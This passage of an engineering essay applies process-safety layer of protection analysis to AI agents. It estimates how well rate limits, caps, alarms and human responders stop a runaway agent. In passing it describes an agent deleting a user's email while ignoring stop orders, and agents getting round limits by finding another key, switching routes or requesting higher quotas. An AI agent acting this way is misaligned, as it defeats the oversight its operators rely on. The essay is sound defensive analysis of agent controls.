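Process engineers treat an alarm in much the same way. The fuel storage standards count the alarm, the operator, the communications between them and the "final element", such as the valve that stops the flow, as a single layer. The layer must have enough time to stop the flow safely, and it can't rely on the part that failed. An alarm from a tank gauge doesn't count as protection if that gauge caused the overfilling, and the response can't depend on closing a valve that failed to close.

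An alarm that relies on an agent's own report may not go off when that report is wrong, just as an alarm that relies on a stuck gauge may not. A cut-off can have the same flaw if it relies on the agent to stop itself. Summer Yue's orders to stop, for example, went to the same model that was deleting her email.

A 2016 presentation by the Health and Safety Laboratory of Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists three cases in which HSE would refuse to credit a human response as independent: the operator uses another layer's final element, relies on the control system's sensor, or has other demands on their time. An engineer who supervises 20 agents while reviewing code would probably fall under the third case. If a person and a budget monitor both stop the agent by revoking the same key, the first case would rule out crediting them separately.

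By plant standards, 166 minutes is generous. The Process Improvement Institute (2026), a process safety consultancy, gives a worked example in which an operator has more than 60 minutes to switch tanks after a low-level alarm. The operator's response could count as a protection layer if the operator can act quickly enough, and the institute recommends describing the response in a troubleshooting guide. It gives another low-level alarm no credit because that alarm is part of the cause.

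The fuel storage standards allow at most a tenfold reduction in accident frequency for an alarm that reaches the operator through the plant's control system. Tenfold is also the customary minimum for a reduction to count, so such an alarm is credited with either a tenfold reduction or none. The same rule would be sensible for an alarm delivered by the agent's harness.

### When nobody is watching

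Suppose nobody watches the agent between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m., and its mistakes are equally likely at any hour. If a mistake starts between 10 p.m. and about 5:14 a.m., the last message goes out before anyone arrives. The chain always fails during those hours, which make up 30% of the day.

The earlier PFD of 0.097 is a reasonable approximation for the remaining 70%, though it is too low for a mistake that starts at 9:55 p.m. The overall PFD is then 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.097, or about 0.37.

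| Arrangement | PFD of the chain | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|
| No limit, and nobody can respond within 200 seconds | 1 | 2 |
| Limit, with someone always watching | 0.097 | 0.19 |
| Limit, with nobody watching from 10 p.m. to 8 a.m. | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| Limit, with nobody ever watching | 1 | 2 |

Without monitoring at night, the chain reduces the accident's frequency by a factor of less than three, so it no longer qualifies as a layer. The analyst could treat day and night as separate scenarios, credit the chain only during the day, and add the two results. The total would be the same, but the split shows that more than four fifths of the accidents happen at night.

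An engineer who sometimes looks at the dashboard before bed wouldn't change this. Under the fuel storage standards, occasional, ad hoc human checks for an overflow get no credit, and any regular checks should follow a formal procedure. A check every two hours through the night would leave at least 45 minutes to stop the agent.

The company could also page an engineer at home. The Process Improvement Institute (2010) says that an analyst who credits a person's response should consider whether that person has the time and physical ability to respond, and that conditions such as fatigue must stay under control for as long as the analysis applies. If the engineer sleeps through three alarms in ten, the chain's PFD at night is about 0.33, which is better than 1 but still too high for the chain to count as an independent protection layer.

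A lower limit at night would help more. At 15 messages a minute with a bucket of 15, the agent needs a little over 11 hours to send 10,000. If a mistake started at 10 p.m., the first person to arrive at 8 a.m. would still have 65 minutes to stop the agent before it finished, if they checked it right away. The operator could also have software revoke the key as soon as the alarm goes off, so nobody would need to be awake.

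### Independent of what?

A plant's basic control system is the ordinary equipment that runs the process. The agent's equivalent is the model and its harness. In the simplest version of LOPA, if the control system causes the accident, no other part of that system counts as a protection layer. The fuel storage standards also describe a less strict version, which allows one layer to share components with the control system if the analyst can show that the layer is independent enough of the fault. That layer can count for at most a tenfold reduction in risk. An analyst would have to show the same independence for a limit inside the harness, and a sentence in the agent's prompt would have little chance of meeting that requirement.

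An outside service's limit has a much better claim to being independent, because another company runs the counter on its own machines, which the model can't access. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) calls for a similar separation, with permissions and independent policy gates that the agent can't waive.

Enforcement by an outside service makes the limit independent of the model, but layer of protection analysis (LOPA) also requires it to be independent of the other layers. Suppose an operator relies on a per-key limit and on a restriction that the key can't delete anything. An agent gets past both at once if it finds another key or switches to a route that neither covers. Multiplying the two layers' probabilities of failure on demand (PFDs) would then understate the chance that both fail. HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023) describes an accident with the same weakness,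 in which a unit that recovers gasoline vapour overfilled because its overfill protection depended on the control system and the two failed together.

The limit may also fail from the same cause as the initiating event. Suppose an overloaded payment service takes too long to reply, so the harness keeps resending a refund that has already gone through. If the service switches off its rate limiting when overloaded, as Cloudflare's can, the overload both starts the loop and removes the limit. The same limit could still be independent of a mistake the model makes when the service isn't overloaded.

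People can be a shared cause too. Primatech gives the example of an operator whose error starts an accident and whose action is also supposed to stop it. An engineer who gives an agent the wrong key may also have set the limit on that key, and may be the one who receives the alarm.

*SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025), a paper on how reliable safety equipment needs to be, notes that full independence between protection layers is often infeasible in complex, interdependent systems. The practical alternative is to look for what the layers share, such as a key, a provider or a person, and count only one of the layers that depend on it.

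### Can the customer rely on the limit?

AWS's *Throttle requests to your REST APIs for better throughput in API Gateway* warns that throttles and quotas are only targets. Small inaccuracies hardly matter for the 10,000 messages. At 50 messages a second, a 30-second lag in the counter would let 1,500 through, which would cut the time needed to send them all only from 166 minutes to 142.

A mistake about the limit's scope would do more damage than a short lag. If 20 instances of the agent share the work and each turns out to have its own counter, the 166 minutes shrink to 7 minutes and 20 seconds. When the provider doesn't document the scope, the operator can't calculate how long they have to respond.

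CCPS's attributes also include access security, which protects a layer from unauthorised changes, and management of change, which requires a formal review before anyone alters it. A customer has little control over either at an outside service. In API Gateway, AWS sets the burst capacity for an account, and *Amazon API Gateway quotas* says customers can't control it or request changes. The default account-wide rate is 10,000 requests a second, so unless the customer sets a lower limit, all 10,000 messages could go through in about a second.

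Customers can ask for a higher rate, and AWS says that requests within the maximum may be approved after a few minutes. An agent with administrative access to the account might be able to request this itself. A provider may also raise a limit without being asked and regard this as an improvement. Doubling the rate and the bucket size would leave the operator with 82 minutes.

Under the fuel storage standards, an audit of a layer must establish how its performance could degrade, what to check, how often, and how to confirm that the checks take place. An operator can't inspect a provider's counter but can test it from outside, for instance by sending 200 messages to a test address as fast as possible and counting how many the service accepts in the first ten seconds. If the limit is a bucket of 60 tokens that refills by one token a second, the service should accept no more than 70.

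Even this test can be risky with providers such as GitHub and Slack, which may ban an app that keeps exceeding a limit. AWS lists untested throttling limits as a bad practice, but that advice is for companies that run their own APIs. A customer who wants to test a provider's limit should ask the provider first. The test also covers only the limit on that day, so the operator would have to repeat it, ideally as a drill in which the burst sets off the alarm and somebody has to revoke a test key.

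### A cap that could qualify by itself

A cap that never resets can stop the agent without the rest of the chain. If the agent's key permanently stops working after 500 requests of one message each, the counter detects when the agent reaches the cap and the service refuses every later request, even if no one is available to respond.

The cap doesn't have to be exact. If the counter lagged and let 1,500 messages past the cap of 500, the total would be 2,000, still far below 10,000. An operator who considers 501 messages a disaster would have no such margin and would need to set the cap well below 500.

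The limit is also easy to test. The operator can create a spare key with the same cap, send 500 harmless requests, and check that the service rejects any more, both immediately and the following month.

As with any fixed total, this holds only if the agent can't get another key and no software renews the cap. The cap also has to be large enough for the agent's ordinary work.

A daily quota doesn't qualify as an independent protection layer. Suppose the operator has a limit of 60 messages a minute and adds a quota of 5,000 a day that resets at midnight. An agent that starts at about 10:38 p.m. can send 5,000 messages before midnight and 5,000 after, finishing in 166 minutes, the same time it would take without the quota.

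The fuel storage standards allow at most a tenfold reduction in risk for instrumented protection that doesn't comply with the process industry's safety standard. That rule doesn't apply to online services, but it is a sensible ceiling for a cap with no data on its failures. With a PFD of 0.1 and two mistakes a year, the cap would leave 0.2 accidents a year, about the same as the chain with someone always watching. The operator couldn't simply multiply the two PFDs to estimate the combined protection, because the cap and the chain may rely on the same provider and key.

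### Where the numbers would come from

There doesn't seem to be a published LOPA of an AI agent, and all the failure probabilities used here for agents' safeguards are assumptions. Several papers cover closely related topics but don't provide these probabilities.

*The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023) applies LOPA to an industrial process that people and AI control together, and compares the method with a Bayesian network, a model that can represent how failures depend on one another. The probabilities of faults such as broken sensors and lost power come from expert judgement and a database of offshore equipment failures. The LOPA calculation gives an accident probability of one in ten million, using a PFD of 0.01 for the basic control system. With the CCPS table's screening figure of 0.1, the accident probability would be ten times higher.

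*Cyber LOPA* (2020) adds security failures to the calculation. This would matter for a hijacked agent because an attacker may deliberately disable one safeguard after another. An accidental fault, such as a stuck gauge, doesn't make the alarm fail too.

*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) traces failures through the layers of an agent system and sorts them into corruption, delay, omission, replay and coupling abuse. A refund that an agent repeats would presumably count as replay. But the paper's layers are parts of the system that can fail, such as planning or data storage, rather than safeguards with a probability of failure on demand (PFD).

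*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) uses the example of a caregiver robot with three layers of safety controls, and assumes that they meet their requirements with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. If the layers failed independently, a LOPA calculation would put the chance of all three failing at 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.0004, or one in 2,500 demands. The paper describes its estimates as illustrative and not a way to certify a real deployment, and none of the three layers is a service's rate limit.

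An operator can collect evidence about the chain's probability of failure on demand (PFD) by running drills. If the chain failed one time in ten, it would have only a 4.7% chance of passing 29 drills in a row, so 29 straight passes would be fairly strong evidence that the PFD is below 0.1. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 0.01 would take 299 passes in a row.

The drills have to resemble the real accident, so 29 drills on weekday mornings provide little evidence that the limit would work on a Saturday night. At one drill a month, an operator would need almost two and a half years to justify a tenfold credit, and would have to start again if the provider changed the limit during that time.
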